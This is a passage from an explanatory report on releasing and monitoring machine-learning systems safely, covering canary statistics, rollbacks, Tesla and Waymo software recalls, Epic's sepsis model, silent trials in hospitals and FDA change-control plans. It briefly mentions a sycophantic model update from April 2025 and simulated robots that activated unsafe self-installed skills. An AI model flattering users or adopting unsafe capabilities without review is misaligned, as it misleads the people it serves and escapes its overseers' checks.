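n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, each group needs about 235,000 cases. The team then expects about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one, so the decision depends on roughly 70 failures among 470,000 cases. If the rate rises by only a tenth, each group needs about 16.5 million cases.

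The shop would need almost four months to detect the doubling, even with half its customers on each version. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second in each group would have enough cases in four minutes, if it could recognise failures immediately and every case was independent.

### Why checking every day raises false alarms

The calculation above also assumes that the team looks at the results once, at the end. During a rollout, the team wants to check them every day and stop as soon as something seems wrong.

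Even if the two versions are equally good, the measured difference between them fluctuates by chance as results come in. A single check at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 25% with 20, so a team that stops at the first alarm will withdraw many harmless changes.

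Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test, which allows repeated checks. At each check, the test computes how many times more likely the data are if the versions differ than if they don't. This ratio starts at 1, and the test raises an alarm only if it reaches 20. When the versions are equally good, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for any number of checks.

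In practice, the system computes a range around the measured difference and raises an alarm if the range excludes zero:

difference ± √{[V(V + τ)/τ] × [−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))]}

Here V is the variance of the difference (the square of its typical chance error), α is 0.05, and τ is a setting for how large a difference to expect. With the τ that Zhao and colleagues recommend, the range extends about 3.1 typical errors each way, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test.

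For example, suppose 70.0% of 10,000 old-version sessions end in an order, compared with 68.6% of 10,000 new-version sessions. An ordinary test raises an alarm at a difference of 1.3 points, so it would flag this 1.4-point drop. The sequential test requires a difference of 2.0 points at this sample size, so monitoring would continue without an alarm. If the drop is still 1.4 points when each group has 25,000 sessions, the sequential test would raise an alarm, because its threshold would have fallen to 1.3 points.

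The guarantee strictly applies only if the team chooses τ in advance, but Zhao and colleagues estimate it from the data. They compared several ways of setting τ in a simulation with 200 checks and chose one that balanced false alarms against missed differences.

This protection makes the test somewhat slower. By their formulas, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 requires about 378,000 cases in each group instead of 235,000. But the alarm comes after about 233,000 on average, and much sooner if the new version is far worse.

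### Many messages from one person

All these numbers depend on the cases being independent. But if one customer's phone can't display the new replies, all 100 of that customer's messages may fail for the same reason. A hundred failures from a hundred customers would be much stronger evidence of a general fault.

Treating such messages as independent makes chance variation look smaller than it is, so false alarms rise again. Zhao and colleagues correct for this with a method called the jackknife. The system randomly divides the users into R groups, keeping each user's activity together. It then recalculates the result R times, leaving out one group each time, and estimates the variance as

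(R − 1)/R × the sum of (result without the group − overall result)²

Suppose 10,000 messages come from ten groups of users, with 1,000 messages each. Nine groups have a failure rate of 1%, and the tenth, which includes a heavy user with a broken app, has a rate of 11%. The overall rate is 2%. Leaving out the tenth group lowers it to 1%, while leaving out any one of the other groups raises it to about 2.1%. The formula gives a typical error of 1 percentage point, compared with 0.14 points if the messages were independent. The 10,000 messages therefore provide about as much information as 196 independent ones.

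An operator could make the same correction from the full records, but the jackknife needs only each group's totals, so Uber can run it continuously without storing every event. Zhao and colleagues ran the sequential test every hour on a week of real data. The false alarm rate rose above the intended 5% when they ignored the dependence between events, but stayed below 5% when they used the jackknife.

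### Who decides to stop

Uber's system can reverse a release by itself, whereas the engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* mostly managed releases by hand. Their companies often retrained models automatically, but engineers reviewed the results and moved each model manually through usually one to four stages.

One reason for caution about automation is that feedback on predictions comes late. One engineer waited at least two weeks for it and sometimes got none. At that engineer's company, a five-day rollout like the one in the table would finish before anyone knew whether the first predictions were right.

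The other reason is that alarms are often false. If a team watches 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if it checks only once. The team can make each test stricter, but then it needs more cases. One engineer said about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and another said nobody knows where to set the limits. People who receive too many alerts start to silence them and then miss real faults.

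*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding, before a canary begins, what will stop it and who has the authority to stop it. It also recommends recording the exact versions, start and end times, amount of traffic, measurements, any alerts and the reason for any rollback. The candidate must not change during the canary, because the results would then come from a version that nobody had tested.

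### What a rollback has to restore

Rolling back to the old model can be quick if it is still loaded, although OpenAI needed about a day to do this for GPT-4o. Uber automatically retires models that go unused for longer than a period their owners set, because they take up memory. The previous version gets no traffic after a full release, so a team that sets a short period could lose the model it needs for a rollback.

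The model also depends on things around it that may have changed with the release:

- Features are the inputs that software calculates from raw data. If the new version measures trip distance in kilometres and the old one expects miles, the old model will treat a 10-kilometre trip as a 10-mile one.
- An index lets a chatbot find relevant documents by comparing lists of numbers that a model has computed from their text. If a new model computed the index, the old one's numbers may not match it, and searches will return the wrong documents.
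- Prompts and filters compensate for the faults of a particular model. One of the interviewed engineers worked on a chatbot that invented opening hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. If the team removes that filter for a better model, a rollback has to bring it back.

This is why Alenezi would roll back the whole configuration. A team can do this only if it has recorded the exact version of every part, and the interviewed engineers found such records extremely hard to maintain. Some kept a simpler or older model as a fallback so they could at least keep the service running. Filters also tend to accumulate, because removing one from a live system can cause unexpected failures.

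A rollback can't undo what the candidate has already done. The shop's chatbot may have refunded the wrong customers, and an AI travel agent may have booked flights. For systems that can act, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends preparing compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking or reclaiming a payment. A team can take these actions only if it has logged what each version did. Some actions can't be remedied, such as sending a private message to a stranger.

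The candidate's outputs can also enter the next model's training data, as ChatGPT's goblins did. Rollback can fail too; in Qin and colleagues' simulations, it succeeded in 79.8% of cases where a new skill began to misbehave after release.

### When a canary costs more than it saves

Every stage also delays good changes. In the robot simulations, robots that installed new skills immediately completed 72.9% of tasks, compared with 67.4% for robots with staged upgrades. But by the last round, the robots that installed skills immediately were activating unsafe ones in 60% of cases, while those with staged upgrades activated none.

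*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, a simulation study from November 2026, makes a stronger case against automatic caution. The researchers used 13 data streams, most of which contain drift, including electricity prices, weather records and flight delays. When a model's accuracy fell far enough, the system retrained it and put the new version through a two-stage canary. The new version handled 20% of cases until 300 of its predictions had known answers, then all cases until 600 more did. The system restored the old version if the new one did clearly worse.

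The study scored each method by its number of correct predictions, minus a penalty for actions such as retraining. With the penalty for retraining set at one wrong prediction, removing the canary raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams and lowered it on one. The remaining stream had no drift, so the system never retrained. Removing the canary also removed rollbacks, because the system could start one only during a canary.

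The canary did badly partly because the correct answers arrived 800 cases late. Its first stage lasted about 2,300 cases, during which the outdated model still made 80% of the predictions. The canary also rejected many new models that would have helped. Its rule for stopping early compared the two models repeatedly without correcting for the repetition, as a sequential test does, and this caused more needless rollbacks. A better canary might therefore have lost less.

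The result is a good reason not to put every routine retraining through a long canary. When the old model is already failing, waiting is also a risk. But the canary could regain its advantage if retraining is expensive, because the system retrained more often without it (on the forest data, for example, 99 times instead of about 60).

The result also may not apply to rare, severe failures, because the study counted every wrong prediction as equally bad. On the forest data, the canary lost about 14,000 points over 581,000 cases. If one bad release could do as much harm as a million ordinary mistakes, the canary would have to reduce the chance of such a release by more than 1.4 percentage points to make up for that loss. The study had no failures of this kind, and its canary was simulated. The researchers had also planned to measure the harm from each bad release separately, but they did not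 run that test.

However, the risk of a serious failure doesn't always justify a small canary, because the canary must be large enough to detect the failure. A canary with 900 cases has only about a 9% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If nobody sees the failure, the team widens the release and exposes everyone to it a few days later. For such failures, a team would do better to test dangerous situations deliberately before release and limit what the candidate can do, for example by requiring a person to approve large refunds.

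## Driving software updated on the road: Tesla in 2021 and Waymo in 2025

A bad release of driving software can injure people, including some who have never used the product, whereas a bad release at Uber usually loses somebody a few dollars or minutes. InsideEVs reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires a recall notice whenever a manufacturer fixes a dangerous defect with an over-the-air update. A recall may therefore involve nothing more than a software update. The notices are public, but the companies write them, so they contain the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

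### Tesla's update of October 2021

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta could steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver had to supervise it. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 to a limited group of early-access customers. According to Popular Science, the company had promised the update to drivers with high safety scores, which the cars calculated from how people drove.

The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla put the number of cars at 11,728 and counted 39 reports that were or might be related to the problem. The press used the figure of 11,704 cars from the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 29 October. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The main danger was that a car might brake for no reason and be hit from behind.

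Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Tesla gives no exact times, but it began the withdrawal less than 24 hours after the release. By Sunday evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning.

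Switching off emergency braking stopped the false alarms but also left drivers without its protection against real hazards. Switching it off was probably the safer choice for a day or so.

The size of the group helped, because Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars. A canary group of 100 cars would probably have produced no reports that weekend.

### A fault that depended on how the car woke up

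The cars had two chips that needed to communicate. One chip sleeps to save power in Sentry Mode, which monitors a parked car, and in Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready to drive itself to its owner. With the new software, the chips could stop communicating when the car woke from either mode. The neural networks that interpret the camera video then ran less regularly, and the software sometimes calculated negative velocities for other vehicles.

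Tesla doesn't explain that last step, but a simplified example shows how irregular timing could cause it. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second follows one travelling at 15, so the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second. The software is designed to receive a new measurement every 0.1 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 0.5 metres. If the network stalls and the next measurement arrives after 0.5 seconds, the gap has shrunk by 2.5 metres. Software that still calculates as if 0.1 seconds have passed will find that the gap is closing at 25 metres per second. Since its own car is travelling at only 20, that would mean the car in front was reversing towards it at 5 metres per second, which would justify braking hard.

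A test that starts with the car fully switched off wakes both chips together, so the fault never occurs, however far the car then drives. Running the software on an office computer with recorded video would also miss it, because no chip has been in sleep mode. Tesla hasn't said which tests the update passed. There are only a few ways to start a car, so a tester could park it in each standby mode, wake it and repeat the usual checks. Tests missed Anthropic's caching bug for a similar reason, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

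### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. US traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for school buses but drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo had deployed broadly by mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road. The feature had been harmless at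 school buses until the predictions it relied on changed, which is the kind of entanglement Sculley and colleagues warned about.

A test that checks only whether the car stops would miss this fault. The test has to continue until the bus pulls in its stop arm, which can take a while. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes one case in which the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed.

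Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. That incident reached the news and prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying a rise in such cases. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November.

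Waymo could perhaps have gone back to the software it used before 20 August, which it says did not behave this way, but that would also have removed any other improvements made since then. Waymo doesn't say whether it considered a rollback.

The formal recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 cars. It recorded the repair that Waymo had already finished installing in November. Waymo attributed 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

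### Violations after the repair

On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin school district in Texas that it had updated the software to fix the problem. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, the car drove past while a student was still in the road.

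Those five don't prove that the correction had failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have had the old software. To determine whether it failed, an investigator needs to know which version each car was running at the time. NHTSA asked Waymo for this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

The later violations are harder to dismiss. One occurred on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Five violations in six weeks, a period that included the winter holidays, are too few to show whether the rate had really fallen from the earlier average of 1.5 a week.

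The January case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented this. To catch the error, a test would have had to include the remote staff and the pictures they see.

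A repair needs the same testing and monitoring as the release it corrects. In this case, the tests should also have checked that cars that now wait longer for school buses don't start blocking ambulances. Waymo validated its correction and rolled it out gradually, but it assured the district too soon. If violations had continued at 1.5 a week, there would have been only about a 5% chance of two school weeks without one. Waymo could have promised an answer in early December, after two full school weeks with the correction in every car.

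### What the bus cameras recorded

Much of the evidence that the problem had continued came from cameras that the Austin school district had put on its buses to catch human drivers. The district began looking for Waymos in the footage only after the Atlanta incident. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing.

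Waymo's cars also record what happens around them, but an automatic search of those recordings may miss the cases the company most needs to find. If the software fails to recognise that a bus has its signals on, a search for buses with active signals won't find the encounter. A camera on the bus can still capture it because the camera doesn't depend on the car's software.

Outside monitoring also has gaps. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because it has these cameras, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. A city may therefore have no reports because nobody is watching for violations.

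The cameras also allow a comparison with human drivers. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, nearly all by human drivers. But Waymos are a small part of the traffic. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, roughly estimates that their record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than people's. A better comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how many encounters its cars have had.

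About 98% of the drivers whom Austin fined in the first semester did not get a second fine. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). A fine does not change how a Waymo drives until the company changes the software that all its cars share.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another violation in Austin on 25 March 2026. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The problem therefore persisted, but the correction may still have helped, since the period after it was much longer than the two months before. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School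 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the incident rates.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, although schools are closed for much of the summer and a citation usually requires a camera or a witness.

### Stages for software that can injure people

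Developers of driving software can put several stages before a wide release:

1. In simulation, the software drives a virtual car. Testers can have a child run out from behind a bus a thousand times with nobody at risk, but the simulated people do only what somebody has programmed.
2. On a closed track, a real car meets a real bus and dummy pedestrians. This adds the sensors and chips, so it could have revealed Tesla's fault if somebody had first left the car in Sentry Mode.
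3. On public roads, a trained driver sits ready to take over. When the driver brakes, though, nobody sees what the car would have done next.
4. The car then drives without anyone at the wheel, but only on certain streets, at certain hours or in good weather.
5. The company adds more cars, places and conditions.

Tesla's early-access drivers were customers with good scores, not trained testers. Waymo was updating a service that already carried passengers, and its system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Koopman argues that if the school-bus behaviour was new that autumn, those miles are weak evidence that the later software was safe, because the cars drove them on an earlier version.

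A company can also return to an earlier stage of a rollout when it finds a fault. In 2026 Waymo discovered that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, and according to NHTSA it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. NHTSA also reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits after finding that its cars might drive into standing water. Austin's school district had demanded a similar restriction in November 2025, that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

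### People who never agreed to take part

Tesla's customers chose to try unfinished software and Waymo's passengers accept the ride, but the drivers behind a Tesla and children getting off a school bus have no say. Releasing an update to fewer cars puts fewer of these people at risk, but still without their consent. The objection was stronger in Austin because the school district responsible for the children had explicitly said no.

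The usual reply is that some failures appear only on real roads. Few testers would have thought to simulate a remote worker giving the wrong answer while other drivers were passing the same bus. Keeping the cars off the road may also lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That is the company's own figure, and an average over all its driving could hide a greater danger at bus stops.

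The need to discover unknown failures justifies some testing on public roads, but it is a weaker reason to continue unchanged once a failure is known. By mid-November 2025, Waymo knew what its cars were doing wrong and at what times of day. It still needed to find out whether the correction worked around real buses, but it could have done that without running the cars driverless. Koopman notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used online school bus tracking services to avoid the buses.

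## Medical AI: silent trials, changes approved in advance and monitoring in use

When a hospital's model fails to warn of an illness, there is no visible event for a camera to record, as there is when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus. The fault can last for years unless somebody compares the model's warnings with the patients' outcomes.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

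In June 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital, and 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis. The team measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without (the AUROC, usually written as a decimal). Random guessing would score 50%. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Epic's fact sheet reported 76% to 83%, but the team found 63%.

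A hospital also has to choose the score at which the model raises an alert. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so only about one alert in eight was correct. It caught 843 cases, but doctors had given antibiotics in time in all but 183 of them.

The two results differed partly because the analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset differently.

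*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by relying on the doctor's judgment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000 patients. When the researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment for sepsis, the model did no better than chance. An offline evaluation on complete records will miss this fault unless the testers cut each record off while a warning would still be useful.

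Epic released a second version in 2022. The company had begun work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses a different kind of model and the international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can fine-tune it on data from its own past patients.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set the alert limit at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

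| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Alert limit needed | Correct rankings | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 82% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 85% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 90% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 92% | 20% |

Version 2 did better at every site than the old version, which kept running in the background. The old version ranked 65% to 84% of pairs correctly, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts would have been right.

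Most of its alerts are still wrong, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. Of 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, about 18 involve sepsis, and the model catches 11 of them. It also wrongly flags about 39 of the other 982, or 4%. Even the site with the best rankings therefore gets roughly four false alerts for every correct one.

Copying another hospital's alert limit is risky. If Michigan used Emory's limit of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. In 2026 Epic told the health-technology reporter Anuja Vaidya that its current model has built-in local customisation to deal with differences between sites. But the results differed this much even though all four health systems had already fine-tuned the model.

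The table also leaves out patients who had developed sepsis by the end of their first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model gives no reliable score in that hour to people without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

### Running a model in silence

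A silent trial is a shadow test in a hospital. The model runs on current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Some babies have a kidney that swells because urine drains poorly. Many recover on their own, but others need surgery, and doctors may monitor these babies for years with repeated scans and sometimes painful tests. The researchers trained a model to predict from an ultrasound image which kidneys would need an operation. They tested it on a random fifth of the original 1,643 scans. When they compared a scan of a kidney that needed surgery with one of a kidney that didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 90% of the time.

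From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 new scans. Its ranking score fell to 50%, and it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

The team first suspected that differences between the patients were the cause. The new children were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 51%. Then the researchers noticed that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the score rose to 84% without any information about age or side.

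The original test couldn't have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images. The team retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans. The version that used only images now ranked 92% of pairs correctly. It caught 99% of the obstructed kidneys but cleared only 52% of the healthy ones, so it was still far from able to replace the doctors' follow-up.

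A silent trial is more valuable for finding faults that are hard to notice in use. A clinic would soon have noticed a model that recommended surgery for every child, but a file format that pushed a few borderline children over the limit would have been much harder to detect.

Many faults arise before the model makes any prediction. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may depend on data that appear in old records but don't exist yet when the prediction is due, such as a diagnosis code that a clerk enters after discharge. Slides can also be unavailable, computing jobs can fail, and a correct result can arrive after the doctor has decided. Their software runs silent trials for pathology, the study of tissue samples, and three institutions have used it with a model that predicts a cancer mutation. It records what happens to every slide, including the ones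 that fail. If a model never completed a tenth of its slides and got 95% of the rest right, it would give a correct and usable answer for only 85.5% of all slides, but without records of the failures its accuracy would appear to be 95%.

Silent trials are becoming common, but hospitals don't yet conduct them in a standard way. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after development, a few of which used silent or staged testing. The studies traced changes in performance to new laboratory tests, different scanners, altered routing of images and a different mix of patients. Most of the studies came from rich countries, and radiology was over-represented, so the review is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common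 they are.

Clinicians don't see the model's output in a silent trial, so their reactions to it go untested. The trial can count the alerts a ward would receive, but it can't show whether nurses would begin to ignore them or whether a doctor would drop a correct diagnosis because the model gave a different one. One study in El Arab and colleagues' review found that AI help improved radiologists' average performance but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones.

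Doctors' agreement with a model is also harder to interpret once they can see its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that agreement may reflect either sensible reliance or overreliance. A hospital can ask doctors to record their own opinion first, and then at least measure how often they change their minds after seeing the output.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how the Montreal Heart Institute gradually introduced a model that estimates from X-ray images how well the heart pumps. The institute first ran the model silently, then showed its results to clinicians, and then moved to monitored use. The platform records the model's version and when clinicians agree with the model or correct it.

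### Changes approved in advance

A medical device maker that improves its model may need the regulator's permission again. If every retraining required a new application, makers would have a reason to leave a flawed model unchanged.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. As FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains, the maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises it, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The plan has three parts, illustrated here with an invented company that sells a kidney model like the one in Toronto:

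| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Once a year, we will retrain the model to read images from new brands of ultrasound machine. Its purpose and the patients' age range will stay the same. |
| Protocol for developing, testing and releasing them | We will test each version on 1,000 scans kept out of training. It must catch at least 95% of obstructed kidneys on every brand and clear as many healthy ones as the old version. Five hospitals will receive it first. |
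| Expected impact | Training on a new brand could make results worse on an old one. The separate limit for each brand guards against this. |

Suppose the retrained model catches 97% of obstructed kidneys overall but only 90% on one older brand. The company can't release it under the plan, and it can't use the good average to justify lowering the limit. *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, says that changes must follow the plan exactly and that a deviation requires a new submission. Offering the model for adults would also require a new submission.

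The main advantage is that the company commits to a limit before it knows the results. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update.

However, the regulator has to look at the number of cases used to test a limit as well as the percentage. If a tenth of the 1,000 scans show obstructed kidneys and the images come from five brands, each brand has about 20 obstructed kidneys. Missing one means detecting 95% of them, and missing two means detecting 90%, so a single child's scan determines whether the model passes.

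The FDA also wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific modifications, as Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change*. A few modifications are easier to test in combination than many. The limit also makes a plan better suited to routine retraining than to an overhaul like Epic's, which replaced both the type of model and the definition of the disease. A plan can only cover what the company foresees, and one written before the Toronto trial might well have left out file formats.

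The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A change that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. As first passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2027 to medical devices that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

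### When the right answer arrives late

A hospital that monitors a model in use has to wait for the patients' outcomes. Suppose 30% of a model's alerts have been correct for a long time, and an update cuts this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, staff need to check this many alerts:

n = [1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 150

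At ten alerts a day, the hospital collects 150 alerts in 15 days. If doctors need another week to confirm the last diagnoses, the hospital learns of the problem about three weeks after the update. By then the model has raised about 220 alerts, including about 22 more false ones than the old version would have produced.

The calculation assumes the hospital already knows the old rate well. If it had to measure the rate for both versions, it would need about 290 alerts from each.

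Checking alerts also does not find the patients the model missed. At MetroHealth, the model flags about 50 of every 1,000 encounters and misses seven sepsis cases among the other 950. Staff would have to review roughly 130 unflagged patients to find one missed case. A hospital could review a random sample of unflagged patients each month, but it would take a long time to detect anything except a large change.

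Some outcomes take much longer than a week to observe. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, the 2022 paper *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also monitoring how well it predicts survival to day five, which gives a result 25 days sooner. The early measure can miss a fault that affects only later deaths, so the 30-day result is still needed.

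### Warnings that need no diagnoses

A hospital can get an even earlier warning by looking for drift in the model's inputs and scores. It might compare the ages and blood tests of this week's patients, and the number of alerts, with last year's. The hospital doesn't have to wait for any diagnosis, but a change in the inputs may be harmless.

The size of a shift in a model's input data can be a poor guide to whether the shift does harm. Suppose a simple model flags anyone whose blood test reads above 2.0. The hospital opens a maternity ward, which adds hundreds of healthy patients with readings around 1.0. The average reading falls sharply and sets off a drift alarm, though the model is as accurate as before for everyone else. Later the laboratory buys a machine that reads 0.2 too high. The average barely moves, but every patient whose true reading is between 1.8 and 2.0 now gets a false alert.

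Testing many inputs at once also produces false alarms by chance, as it does in a software rollout. And with many thousands of patients, the hospital will detect real differences that are too small to matter.

The right response to a shift depends on its cause. If alerts increase in January because more patients are seriously ill, raising the alert limit will hide real cases. If they increase because of the laboratory's new machine, the hospital should correct the readings. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work showing that a team that confuses a change in the patients' characteristics with a change in how common the disease is can adjust the scores in a way that makes them less accurate.

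Drift measures can still be useful if they concentrate on harmful shifts. The same review describes a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals, in which a system detected harmful changes without needing diagnoses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a model that researchers updated whenever the system detected drift had an AUROC 0.44 higher than one they left unchanged. Since the maximum AUROC is 1, the unchanged model can have scored at most 0.56, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Few changes in a hospital are as drastic as a pandemic, so the usual gain is probably much smaller.

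### When a good model looks wrong

The drop from 30% to 20% correct alerts may come from doctors acting on the alerts rather than from a fault in the model. If doctors prevent a third of the predicted emergencies, the share of alerts followed by an emergency will fall by a third, and the model will look worse in the records even though it helped.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, analyse this problem. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would have an emergency if the hospital had no model. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 emergencies:

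| | If the alerts had changed nothing | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
| Emergencies among the 800 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 40% | 20% |
| Emergencies the model caught | 80% | 67% |

A team that trusts the records might switch the model off or retrain it on them. Retraining would teach the model that patients with these warning signs usually recover, so it would give them lower scores. Doctors would then no longer treat these patients early, and the emergencies would return.

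Ansari and colleagues simulated the effect by editing the records used to test a published hospital model. The model appeared worse when simulated doctors treated flagged patients more often and when the treatment worked better, although its predictions never changed.

Their correction adds the prevented emergencies back. The true share of correct alerts is

observed share + (emergencies prevented because of the model / number of alerts)

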